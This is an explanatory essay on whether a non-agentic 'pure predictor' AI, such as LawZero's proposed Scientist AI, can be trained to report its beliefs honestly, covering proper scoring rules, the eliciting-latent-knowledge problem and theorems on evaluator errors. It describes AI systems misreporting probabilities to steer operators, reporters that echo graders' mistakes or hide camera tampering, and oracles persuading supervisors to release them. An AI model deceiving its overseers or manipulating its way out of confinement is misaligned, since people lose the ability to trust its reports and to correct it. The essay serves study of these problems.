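# Can a Pure Predictor Be Trusted to Report Its Beliefs Honestly?

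## What a pure predictor is and what an honest report would be

A pure predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its developers train it only to estimate, never to bring about an outcome. Such systems interest AI safety researchers because today's chatbots are trained to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that people approve of. Approval is a poor guide to accuracy, since a model can also earn it by flattery. A system with no goal for its answers to serve might give more dependable warnings. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its scientific director, has built a research programme on that hope. Its proposed design, Scientist AI, is a pure predictor surrounded by separate code that people can inspect.

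Suppose a chemical plant's operators want to vent a compound into the air. They give a predictor the statement "Releasing this compound tonight will injure people in the town." The context contains the quantity, the weather and a laboratory test result. The predictor returns 0.7. Can the operators take 0.7 as what the system believes, or might something else have produced it?

### Predictors, agents and beliefs

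LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of the same form, in which the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also computes probabilities, but they measure how likely a piece of text is to come next. If most of what people have written about a compound is reassuring, "harmless" may be a very probable next word even when the compound damages the lungs.

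In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define a predictor as a function Q that assigns a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1 to each pair of a context x and a statement y. The function is stateless, meaning its output depends on the current question and does not depend on memory of earlier ones.

An agent, by contrast, observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. This definition comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, which adds that agency comes in degrees. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. For example, a language model with internet access has many affordances, while a weighing scale has almost none.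 LawZero wants a system with a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. Such a predictor can still forecast what agents will do, including agents who lie.

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. They argue that a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss has no such preference, but that a design choice as small as doubling the weight on one class introduces one. At the plant, if the developers give injuries double weight in the loss, a system that believes the probability of injury is 0.7 minimises its expected loss by reporting 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. The operators may well want extra caution, but they should add it when they decide what to do, because a number that already includes it is no longer an estimate of how likely injuries are.

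Talk of what a system "believes" is contentious because philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Some take it to be an internal representation, others a disposition to behave in certain ways. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by representing a system's beliefs as a causal model, which consists of a set of variables, the causal links between them, and the probabilities that go with those links. This doesn't require assuming that the system has a mind. A belief is then the probability that the system's model gives to a statement, and a report is the system's output when someone asks about that statement, which can differ from the belief.

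Bayes' rule describes how beliefs ought to follow from evidence. Suppose that of every 100 compounds of this type, 25 would injure people if a plant released them in this quantity. Before any test, the probability of injury is 0.25, which is called the prior. A laboratory test comes back positive for 21 of the 25 harmful compounds and 9 of the 75 harmless ones. The plant's compound tests positive, so it is one of 30 that do, of which 21 are harmful. The probability of injury therefore rises to 21/30, or 0.7, which is called the posterior.

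Scientist AI applies the same rule on a much larger scale. Its prior, P₀, covers causal models of the world written as programs of any length, and gives shorter programs more weight. The data, Dₙ, are n recorded observations, and the posterior is Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

The last term is the latent variable, a fact that the questioner cannot observe directly but the system may be able to infer. The operators can read the test result but cannot see whether the compound will damage lungs at the concentration that people in the town will breathe. The system may be able to infer more than the questioner even when both have the same data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its laser scanner's measurements to both a human and the drone's AI. The human sees a cloud of points, while the AI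 may infer the size and shape of an object. A predictor is most useful on questions like these, which are also the ones where its users are least able to check its answers.

### Three ways an answer can fail

Suppose the predictor returns 0.1, the operators vent the compound, and people are hurt. One explanation is that the laboratory mislabelled the sample, so the system believed something false and reported it faithfully. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a football referee who gives a wrong offside decision because linesmen who are right 99% of the time are mistaken, and nobody in the referee's position could have done better.

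Copying is a different fault, in which the system repeats what people say instead of reporting what its internal model predicts. Its internal model may put the probability of injury at 0.7, but the system calls the compound safe because the manufacturer's leaflets do. A human simulator, a model that answers as its human evaluators would, has a similar fault. LawZero's main defence against copying is contextualization, which rewrites training text so that "source S said X" looks different from "X is true".

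The system may also use its answer to steer the operators. A system that gained something from the release would have a reason to report 0.1, while one that wanted to protect the town might report 0.99 to make sure the operators stopped. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on question-answering systems, lists a subtler possibility, in which an imagined system manipulates its users into asking easier questions.

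The operators see the same 0.1 whichever fault produced it. Better data would fix the error but might not stop the copying or the steering, since a system with either of those faults can already hold the right belief.

### Two meanings of "honest"

For Friedl and colleagues, an answer is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it is the system's best guess, meaning that, given what the system observes, its own model gives no other answer a higher probability. They call the systems they study agents, but say their results apply equally to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

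Friedl and colleagues had in mind flat assertions of the kind that chatbots make. This matters for questions about harm, because a flat assertion doesn't show how likely the harm is. A system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to injuries is honest if it answers "yes, people will be injured", and the same answer would be honest at 0.51 or 0.99. At 0.3 the honest answer is "no", which leaves out a 30% chance of injuries. Friedl and colleagues recognise that a question can also ask for a probability, and that their definition would then need adapting. For a predictor, the natural adaptation is that the probability it reports should equal the probability in its own model.

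Bengio and colleagues use "honest" differently, to describe a predictor that is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The prior, the class of models and the data determine its outputs, and preferences about the effects of an answer play no part. They compare the predictor with the posterior, a mathematical object outside the network. They chose the posterior because it has no reporting policy separate from its probabilities, so nothing can be withheld. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad.

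A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a predictor that answered 0.25 for every compound in the example would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing dangerous compounds from safe ones.

A system can be honest in the first sense and fail in the second. Friedl and colleagues describe another referee, who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes and ignores their accurate reports. He is honest because he says what he believes. A predictor that had learned to distrust a reliable laboratory would likewise report 0.25, in line with its own model, when the evidence supports 0.7.

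The reverse case is more troubling for anyone who wants warnings. Bengio and colleagues aim for "epistemic caution", which rules out confidence that the posterior does not support. With their tolerance set at 0.1, a predictor fails if it reports more than 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, or less than 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.10. Suppose the data nearly settle the plant's question and the posterior is 0.97. The network's inner layers represent the fact that the compound turns into an irritant gas in damp air, but the part that produces the output doesn't use this, and the report is 0.5. The predictor passes the test of caution because 0.5 is not a confident answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge hidden in this way "does not violate the epistemic caution condition as defined". Their training objective does count 0.5 as an error, and the gap should close with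 enough computing power, but some of it can remain at any finite level of training.

A predictor can also leave knowledge unreported because no sentence expresses it. It answers questions about statements in language, but its network might represent a regularity in the shapes of molecules that no statement names. It could then answer every question anyone asked with a probability close to the posterior and never reveal the regularity. LawZero's design includes an Explainer, a second model that proposes, in ordinary language, the intermediate statements on which an estimate relies. This helps with knowledge that words can express, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train a capable system to report what it believes even about facts that its questioners cannot check.

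Both kinds of honesty are hard to verify, because no one can compute the exact posterior and developers cannot directly read a network's beliefs from its internal numbers.

### How to reward a true probability

If a system receives one point for each correct yes-or-no answer and nothing for a wrong one, its best policy is to give its best guess. It has no reason to reveal whether it was 51% or 99% sure, because its expected reward depends only on which answer it picks. Eliciting that probability requires a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability.

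The oldest well-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if people suffer injuries and 0 if they do not. The loss is the square of the difference between the report and the outcome, and lower is better. A system that believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If it reports 0.9 instead, it expects

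0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

Exaggeration adds 0.04 to the expected loss. In general, for a belief p and a report q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and the report can't change it. The second term is the loss added by misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One example is a rule that sets the loss equal to the absolute difference between report and outcome. A system that gives an event a probability of 0.7 then expects a loss of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reports 1, so it does better by feigning certainty. The logarithmic loss, which developers commonly use to train neural networks, is proper, like the Brier score.

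Proper scores also penalize predictors that are calibrated but useless. The predictor that always reports 0.25 has an average Brier loss of about 0.19 over the 100 compounds. One that uses the laboratory test, and reports 0.7 after a positive result and about 0.06 after a negative one, is also perfectly calibrated, but its average loss is about 0.10.

All of this depends on two conditions. First, someone must eventually observe the outcome, or the report can't be scored. Some latent facts are eventually observed. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. But if the operators read 0.7 and cancel the release, no one will ever find out what it would have done. Second, the report must not affect the outcome. If a report of 0.9 leads the town to evacuate and nobody is hurt, the predictor takes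 a loss of 0.81 even though the warning worked, and the arithmetic above no longer shows that honest reporting minimises expected loss.

LawZero's design tries to avoid the first difficulty by training the system to match the posterior. The prior and the data determine a statement's posterior probability, even if nobody ever learns whether the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero only at the posterior. They argue that a practical system can come close to this target even on questions without observable answers, but their argument relies on assumptions that still need testing.

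Friedl and colleagues point out a further limit. The theory of scoring rules assumes a forecaster who already cares about the score and derives what that forecaster should say, but training has to produce such a forecaster in the first place. A developer wants a system that keeps reporting its beliefs in ordinary use, when its reports aren't scored, and a proper rule cannot guarantee that training will produce one.

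### Oracles, tools and LawZero's claim

The hope of getting safe answers from a powerful AI is older than LawZero. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined what they called an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded in *Thinking inside the box* that even this narrow role presents considerable challenges. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke made the worry explicit in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), where they model the oracle as an agent that maximises reward, receives the greatest possible reward for escaping its confinement, and has at least one available answer that would eventually get it released. They also mention informal experiments in which people playing the oracle persuaded people playing its supervisor to let it out surprisingly often.

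Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this picture overlooked how most software works. In a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, he gave the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the critique. He distinguished tool AIs from agent AIs in a passage quoted in *Tools versus agents*. A tool AI calculates which action would maximise some parameter and then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent AI makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

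Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a "tool" sounds safe only until someone tries to program one. A tool that explains its plans must choose among many possible explanations by some criterion. If it favors explanations that make the user's expectations accurate, a hopeless prognosis can score well because it makes the patient give up, which helps it come true. If it favors explanations that lead to a good result, it may tell the user something false to get that result.

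Part of this objection does not apply to a pure predictor. Karnofsky's tool and his agent both search for the best action, whereas a predictor only returns a probability for a statement that someone else has chosen. But Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a person could turn a non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding it the results. Yudkowsky's demand for mathematics also still applies, because a careless definition of accuracy could reward self-fulfilling forecasts.

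LawZero's proposal differs from earlier work on oracles, which Bengio and colleagues describe as trying to contain an already complete superintelligence in a box. They propose to train the system inside the box, in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

LawZero made the claim public in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, a statement published on July 2, 2026. In it, Bengio described a system that would apply the scientific method mechanically and was meant to "report its beliefs honestly, including about what might harm us". The statement presents a formal safety argument that rests on assumptions and covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

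Bengio's phrase "its beliefs" is closer to honesty as Friedl and colleagues define it, but the paper behind the phrase argues for honesty in the other sense, closeness to the posterior. The paper therefore gives the plant's operators reasons to expect that 0.7 would be an estimate drawn from the evidence, with no motive behind it, but weaker reasons to think that the number reflects all the information the network has about the compound.

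## Why a trained model may answer as its evaluators would

If a predictor leaves out things its network has learned, the obvious remedy is more training, in which people grade its answers and it learns to earn good grades. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained why this might produce a system that answers as its graders would instead of reporting its own beliefs. The report, from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name, often shortened to ELK.

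### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A camera watches the room, and an AI operates the vault's security devices, often in combinations too complicated for people to follow. The AI's core is a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve of.

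Some of those actions could let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. People would approve of that video because it looks the same as a video of a safe diamond. Yet a model that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must somehow represent the tampering. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that shares the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter has the same role as the pure predictor in the chemical plant example.

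The developers can train the reporter only on situations that people understand. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter when its answers match people's labels. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the model's own picture of the room into human terms. If the model records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". A human simulator ignores most of that picture and uses the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

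Both reporters answer the training questions correctly, so they have exactly the same loss and the training data can't distinguish them. When the AI later finds a way of tampering that nobody would notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the training labels contain mistakes, the simulator gets a better score than the translator, because only the simulator reproduces them.

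### Repairs and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for a remedy by proposing a training method, describing a situation in which it would fail, and starting again. They rejected a method over a single conceivable failure, however unlikely, because they wanted one that would still work on systems far more capable than people.

The first attempted fix was to get better labels. A trusted operator tampers with the vault while other people watch, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and notice nothing. A reporter that copies the observers now gets the question wrong. But a reporter that simulates what a person would conclude after checking all hundred still answers correctly. It gives a wrong answer only when the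 AI exploits something no person would think of, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory.

Christiano and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, may acquire knowledge of physics with less computation than any process that people can follow. If so, the vault's AI could know more physics than the people labelling its behaviour, even if AI assistants with the same computing budget taught them more.

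Another approach keeps the training data unchanged and penalises some feature of the human simulator. A penalty on complexity might favour honesty, because the simulator must contain a model of how people reason while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but the length of that dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as physical fields, a translator that counts the people in it must build up from fields to atoms, molecules and solid bodies. The simulator stays the same size however complex the predictor becomes, so beyond some point it is simpler than the translator.

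A subtler way to distinguish the translator from the simulator is by timing. A predictor that works through events in order will represent the theft before it has finished the video. The translator can answer at that point, while the simulator seems to need the finished video, so developers could penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the computation. This penalty could fail if a robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, whether or not the robber then steals it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it established either that the diamond would be safe or that people would think so. This reporter would often finish before the translator but would miss the theft.

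None of these methods survived, but Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method without counterexamples existed.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as the organisers needed a new counterexample to defeat it. The organisers received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the largest prize, and most entries explored approaches that the organisers had already considered. Xu wrote afterwards that a full solution was still plausible, with maybe one chance in three.

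Some entrants proposed that an honest reporter's answers should change gradually. Suppose a robber repeatedly raises a screen in front of the camera, faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. Events in the room hardly differ between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalise such flips between situations that the predictor represents in similar ways. The organisers' counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the representation but reverses the fact it states, so in this case the honest reporter's answers change abruptly.

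Others suggested using a series of increasingly careful evaluators. If developers tag each label with the quality of the evaluator who gave it, a model might learn the trend and extend it to an evaluator who makes no mistakes. The organisers objected that the model could learn how evaluators produced the labels, and then behave badly when given a tag that no evaluator in the data could have had.

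*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on a language model that judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and more suggestible evaluators gave more reward for agreeing with wrong answers. When a prompt after training described an evaluator stricter than any the model had met, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, however, the model kept agreeing with users who were wrong. The experiment also doesn't address the hard part of the problem, because anyone can check a one-digit sum and the less suggestible evaluators in training already gave more reward for the truth than for agreement.

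### The weather reporter

The counterexamples from 2021 and 2022 are stories about what training might produce. Friedl and colleagues turned the underlying worry into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which things affect which others, and what information a system has when it makes a decision. Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather:

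Y → M₁, M₂, M₃ → D → U

Here Y is whether the sun was shining, the three Ms are measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, D is the AI's answer, and U is its reward in training. Further arrows run from the question to both D and U, and from the measurements to U. The AI and its developers can both read the measurements, but nobody measures the sunshine. The AI can infer it because sunshine affects the measurements. No arrow runs from Y to U because the developers don't observe the sunshine, so they can't reward an answer by checking it against Y.

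Let o stand for everything the AI observes, and Pr_A for the probabilities in its own model of the world. In these terms, the best-guess definition of honesty makes the answer D = y honest if and only if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

If the AI assigns a probability of 0.6 to sunshine, 0.2 to rain and 0.2 to fog, "The sun is shining" is the only honest answer. Developers can't reward honesty directly, because the AI's probabilities, Pr_A, are hidden inside the network. They can reward true answers wherever they know the truth, and hope that this makes the AI honest.

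Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which a system's honest answers are also true. The system must be "robustly capable", meaning that its behaviour remains optimal when its environment changes. For example, if it learns that its wind gauge is stuck at zero, it ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from other measurements. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already shown that, in most environments of a certain kind, a system can adapt this well only if it has learned a nearly correct causal model. The theorem also requires the observations to determine the answer, so that a perfectly accurate model would give the true answer a probability of 1. A system whose probabilities are off by at most ε then gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε is below one half, the system always considers the true answer the most likely, so its honest answer is the true one.

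That second requirement is hard to meet. At the chemical plant, the evidence supported a probability of 0.7, so it did not settle whether the release would injure people. Even a system with a perfect model could honestly answer "yes" and be wrong. Theorem 4.1 therefore does not cover many of the questions people most want forecast.

### When the evaluator is wrong

The reward in training usually comes from an evaluator, who may also have to guess. Suppose the system earns 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's verdict, E, and 0 when it doesn't. Random mistakes in E do little harm. If the evaluator gets a random 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the true answer still earns 0.9 on average and the false one 0.1.

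Training rewards a system for repeating evaluator mistakes that it can predict. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the sun never shines on a rainy day. On a warm day with a brief shower, the measurements may make sunshine likely, but "no sun" scores 1 and "sun" scores 0. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable when the value of y that maximises Pr(E = y | o) differs from the value that maximises Pr(Y = y | o). They prove (Theorem 5.1) that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. Such a system gives the evaluator's answer because that answer scores highest.

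A proper scoring rule does not fix this. Such a rule rewards a system for stating its true probability of whatever the developers score, and here that is the evaluator's verdict. If a system gives injuries a probability of 0.7 but thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that the evaluator will label the release harmful, it minimises its expected loss by reporting 0.1.

Real systems fall short of the theorem's ideal, and this can make them more honest. Harris and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker models' errors. But this source of honesty is fragile, because a system that gets better at predicting its grades also gets better at reproducing the evaluator's mistakes.

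Theorem 5.2 shows that a risk remains even if developers train only on questions that the evaluator gets right. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. The engineer is right about every program in the training set but would miss subtle bugs in some other programs. A system that aims to match the truth and one that aims to match the engineer behave identically in training. If the training method selects only on training performance, it may produce the one that aims to match the engineer.

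The same thing could happen at the chemical plant. A toxicologist correctly labels 1,000 compounds as harmful or harmless. The developers then ask about 100 new compounds, 20 of which turn into an irritant gas in damp air. The toxicologist doesn't know about this reaction and would call all 20 harmless. A reporter that knows the chemistry and answers honestly would call them harmful, while a human simulator would give the toxicologist's answer.

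| | Correct in training, out of 1,000 | Correct on new compounds, out of 100 | Answers the toxicologist would approve on new compounds, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 80 | 100 |

A developer who began with even odds on the two reporters should still have even odds after training, since each was certain to get all 1,000 questions right. Another 10,000 questions of the same kind would not change those odds. If the toxicologist then graded the new answers, she would mark the honest reporter down on exactly the 20 compounds where people need its warning. Further training on her grades would favour the simulator, as in Theorem 5.1.

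Laboratory tests would be more useful than her opinion. If the developers tested 10 of the 100 new compounds, chosen at random, in damp air, they would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 20, which would be enough to expose this simulator. The tests wouldn't expose a simulator of a toxicologist who knew about damp air but not about some other reaction. The same difficulty defeated the vault's trusted operator.

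### Ways around the theorem

Theorem 5.2 shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Its most important assumption is indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two systems if, as far as the developers know, it could return either. The theorem therefore depends partly on the developers' ignorance, and it would no longer apply if they learned that their method favours honest reporters.

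Real training favours some functions over others, and Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simpler ones first. This bias works like a prior over reporters. If it favoured the honest reporter by 99 to 1, the odds would still be 99 to 1 after 1,000 questions that both reporters answered correctly. The bias would then be the only reason to trust the reporter, and nobody has shown that it favours honesty. It might favour the simulator, as the example of the predictor built on physical fields suggests.

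Christiano and colleagues saw more promise in penalising computing time. A translator can reuse the predictor's work on what happens in the vault, while a simulator has to reason through the scene again from a person's point of view. Translation might still be slower if the predictor is very large, but they could not rule out a set of training questions hard enough to make honesty the faster policy. The 2023 experiments are also somewhat encouraging. The strong models gave true answers more reliably when they were first trained on unlabelled material related to the task, possibly because this made the relevant concept easier to find.

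Developers can also examine how a model computes its answers. Two networks can give the same 1,000 answers but compute them differently, and a developer who can detect the difference can use it to choose between them. The Alignment Research Center told contestants that better data would probably not be enough and that they would need to "open up the black box" by making the training loss depend on a model's structure. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, such as probes of a network's internal activity, could supply feedback during training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later attempt to tell whether a model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or only that it will appear to.

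The result can apply even to a system without goals, because the argument requires only a function from questions to answers. If a pure predictor's training targets are human verdicts, it learns to predict those verdicts, and so can be a human simulator without wanting anything. How far the result applies to Scientist AI therefore depends on its training data. Bengio and colleagues plan to record people's judgements in that data as claims that someone made.

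### When concepts do not match

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This assumption makes the developers' task easier, so dropping it would not remove the problem that Theorem 5.2 identifies. Dropping it would also add a difficulty, because the definition of honesty compares the probabilities that the system's model gives to values of Y, and that comparison has no meaning if Y does not appear in the model.

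Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. In one of their examples, an AI makes long-term forecasts from principles about societies that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messier cases, in which people would not recognise the machine's internal quantities as concepts at all. A predictor at the plant might forecast hospital admissions accurately without representing anything that neatly matches "injury". If asked whether the release will injure people, it might have no belief to translate, but it could still predict what a person would say.

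Some evidence suggests that human and machine concepts often agree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that researchers have found many human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks, and that different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. They then consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when a translation between those variables is guaranteed to exist.

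Wentworth and Lorell use the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as one example. Anyone can work it out from any sizeable region of the gas, and once they know it, the details of one region give no further information about another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable has both properties, it can be calculated from whatever hidden variable the other agent uses to explain how the regions are related. They also prove that, without further assumptions, this is guaranteed only for variables with both properties. So if a human concept behaves like temperature, an AI that predicts the same observations must have the information needed to express it, although training might still fail to find the translation. The position of the diamond behaves like this as long as every frame of the video shows where it is. The guarantee no longer applies after a theft that leaves no trace on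 camera, because no frame then shows where the diamond is.

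## Training data that separates facts from claims

LawZero's first step against the human simulator is to change the training text. An ordinary language model learns to continue a manufacturer's leaflet, a doctor's note and a crank's website, all presented in the same form. Bengio told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that anyone using such a model can only ask it how a person would respond. Contextualization marks claims and facts differently in the training text, so that users can ask questions in the form used for facts.

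### From documents to records

Bengio and colleagues count directly measured values, the outputs of computations that someone has run, and proven statements as facts. They turn everything else into a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain place and time. This record is true even when the claim inside it is false. One of their examples is a Flat Earth Society web page, which stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset can record that the page said this without teaching the predictor that the claim is right. Text that makes no claim can be recorded the same way, so "Hello!" becomes the fact that someone said hello. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called this step a "truthification pipeline" because every statement it produces is supposed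 to be true.

Suppose three documents mention the chemical plant's compound.

| Original document | Record in the dataset | What remains to be estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's leaflet: "Safe to release in this quantity" | Claim: the manufacturer stated this in its 2024 leaflet | Whether the release is safe |
| Hospital record: "Lung damage caused by the compound" | Claim: a doctor at the hospital wrote this in March 2025 | Whether the compound caused the damage |
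| Laboratory test result | Fact: the test on this sample was positive | Whether the compound will injure people |

The hospital record goes into the dataset as a claim because, although the doctor examined the patient, the cause of the damage is still the doctor's judgement. The laboratory result goes in as a fact, but only about a single test. Whether the release would injure people is a latent variable. The dataset doesn't record it as a fact, so the predictor has to give it a probability.

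### Learning about something nobody recorded

Most of what people have written would enter the dataset as claims, especially outside mathematics and the sciences, so a network trained on it might get little training on the factual form. Bengio and colleagues use the Explainer to supply that training. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the statements that might explain the record. It can add others, such as "the manufacturer tested the compound only in dry air". The predictor then assigns a probability to each statement, so it must estimate whether the claim is true as well as whether someone made it.

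As a simplified example, suppose doctors write notes like this one about 40% of harmful compounds and, by mistake, about 10% of harmless ones. A predictor that gives the compound a probability p of being harmful gives such a note a probability of 0.4p + 0.1(1 − p), which is 0.16 if p is 0.2 and 0.34 if p is 0.8. Because the note is in the training data, training favours a higher p. Training on the leaflet favours a lower p if manufacturers call 80% of harmless compounds safe but only 60% of harmful ones.

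Bayes' rule gives the probability of injury after each of the three documents. Of 100 compounds, 25 are harmful. Manufacturers call 15 of the harmful ones and 60 of the harmless ones safe, so the leaflet lowers the probability from 0.25 to 15/75, or 0.2. Doctors write notes about 6 of those 15 and 6 of those 60, so a note raises it to 6/12, or 0.5. The laboratory test is seven times as likely to be positive for a harmful compound as for a harmless one, so a positive result raises it to 7/8, or 0.875. The calculation assumes that, among harmful compounds and among harmless ones, the documents are independent of one another.

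The operators can now ask for the probability of two statements. "The manufacturer's next leaflet will call the compound safe" might get 0.95, because companies seldom revise their leaflets. "Releasing this compound tonight will injure people in the town" gets 0.875. The two answers are compatible, but the operators need only the second.

Recording who said what also helps when sources copy one another. Suppose ten retailers paste the leaflet into their websites. A predictor that treated each page as an independent assessment would lower its estimate from 0.875 to about 0.28. With a causal model in which retailers copy manufacturers, the predictor can explain the pages without counting them as new evidence, so its estimate stays at 0.875. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a similar example, in which the predictor can explain any number of claims that the Earth is flat by the existence of a group with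 false beliefs.

The Explainer also helps when someone asks a question. It might propose the statement "The compound turns into an irritant gas in damp air". If the predictor gives this a probability of 0.85, and gives injuries a probability of 0.95 if it is true and 0.45 if it is false, the average is

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.875.

Real questions involve too many possible statements to add up this way, so the system draws a few sets of statements from the Explainer, samples their truth values from the predictor, and averages the results. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth", since every probability still comes from the predictor. The operators can also see the statements, so if the estimate depends on damp air, they can check the humidity.

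### Epistemic caution

Epistemic caution, which rules out near-certainty that the posterior does not share, has a precise definition for any tolerance ρ between 0 and 1. The predictor fails on a question if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ.

A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of users' questions on which it fails shrinks towards zero as training continues.

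The choice of ρ matters to the operators. Suppose the posterior is 0.875 and the report is 0.06. The report passes at ρ = 0.1, where only reports below 0.05 count as confident denials, but fails at ρ = 0.2, where the cut-off is 0.1. Operators who would vent the compound whenever the report was below 0.1 therefore need the guarantee at ρ = 0.2. Even then, they can conclude only that the posterior is no higher than 0.2.

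The proof that Scientist AI will be cautious is short. Every failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the report and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that such gaps become rare with enough training, so failures become rare too. Most of the difficulty is in that assumption. The guarantee also covers users' questions as a whole, so a predictor can meet it and still be overconfident on unusual ones, such as a question about a compound unlike any in the data. Those may be the questions on which the operators most need help.

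Near-certainty is also of limited use for events that are uncertain, such as future injuries. Bengio proposes asking about the probability itself. The statement "The posterior probability of injury is between 0.85 and 0.90" is either true or false, given the prior and the data, and enough computation could settle it. If developers knew that the predictor was never off by more than 0.05, a report of 0.875 would place the posterior between 0.825 and 0.925. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring that error to future work.

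### Do facts explain the data better than opinions?

A causal model could, in principle, explain every document by what people believe and repeat, without referring to what is true. But Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the causal models with most of the posterior weight will typically give latent facts a central role (Assumption 4.10).

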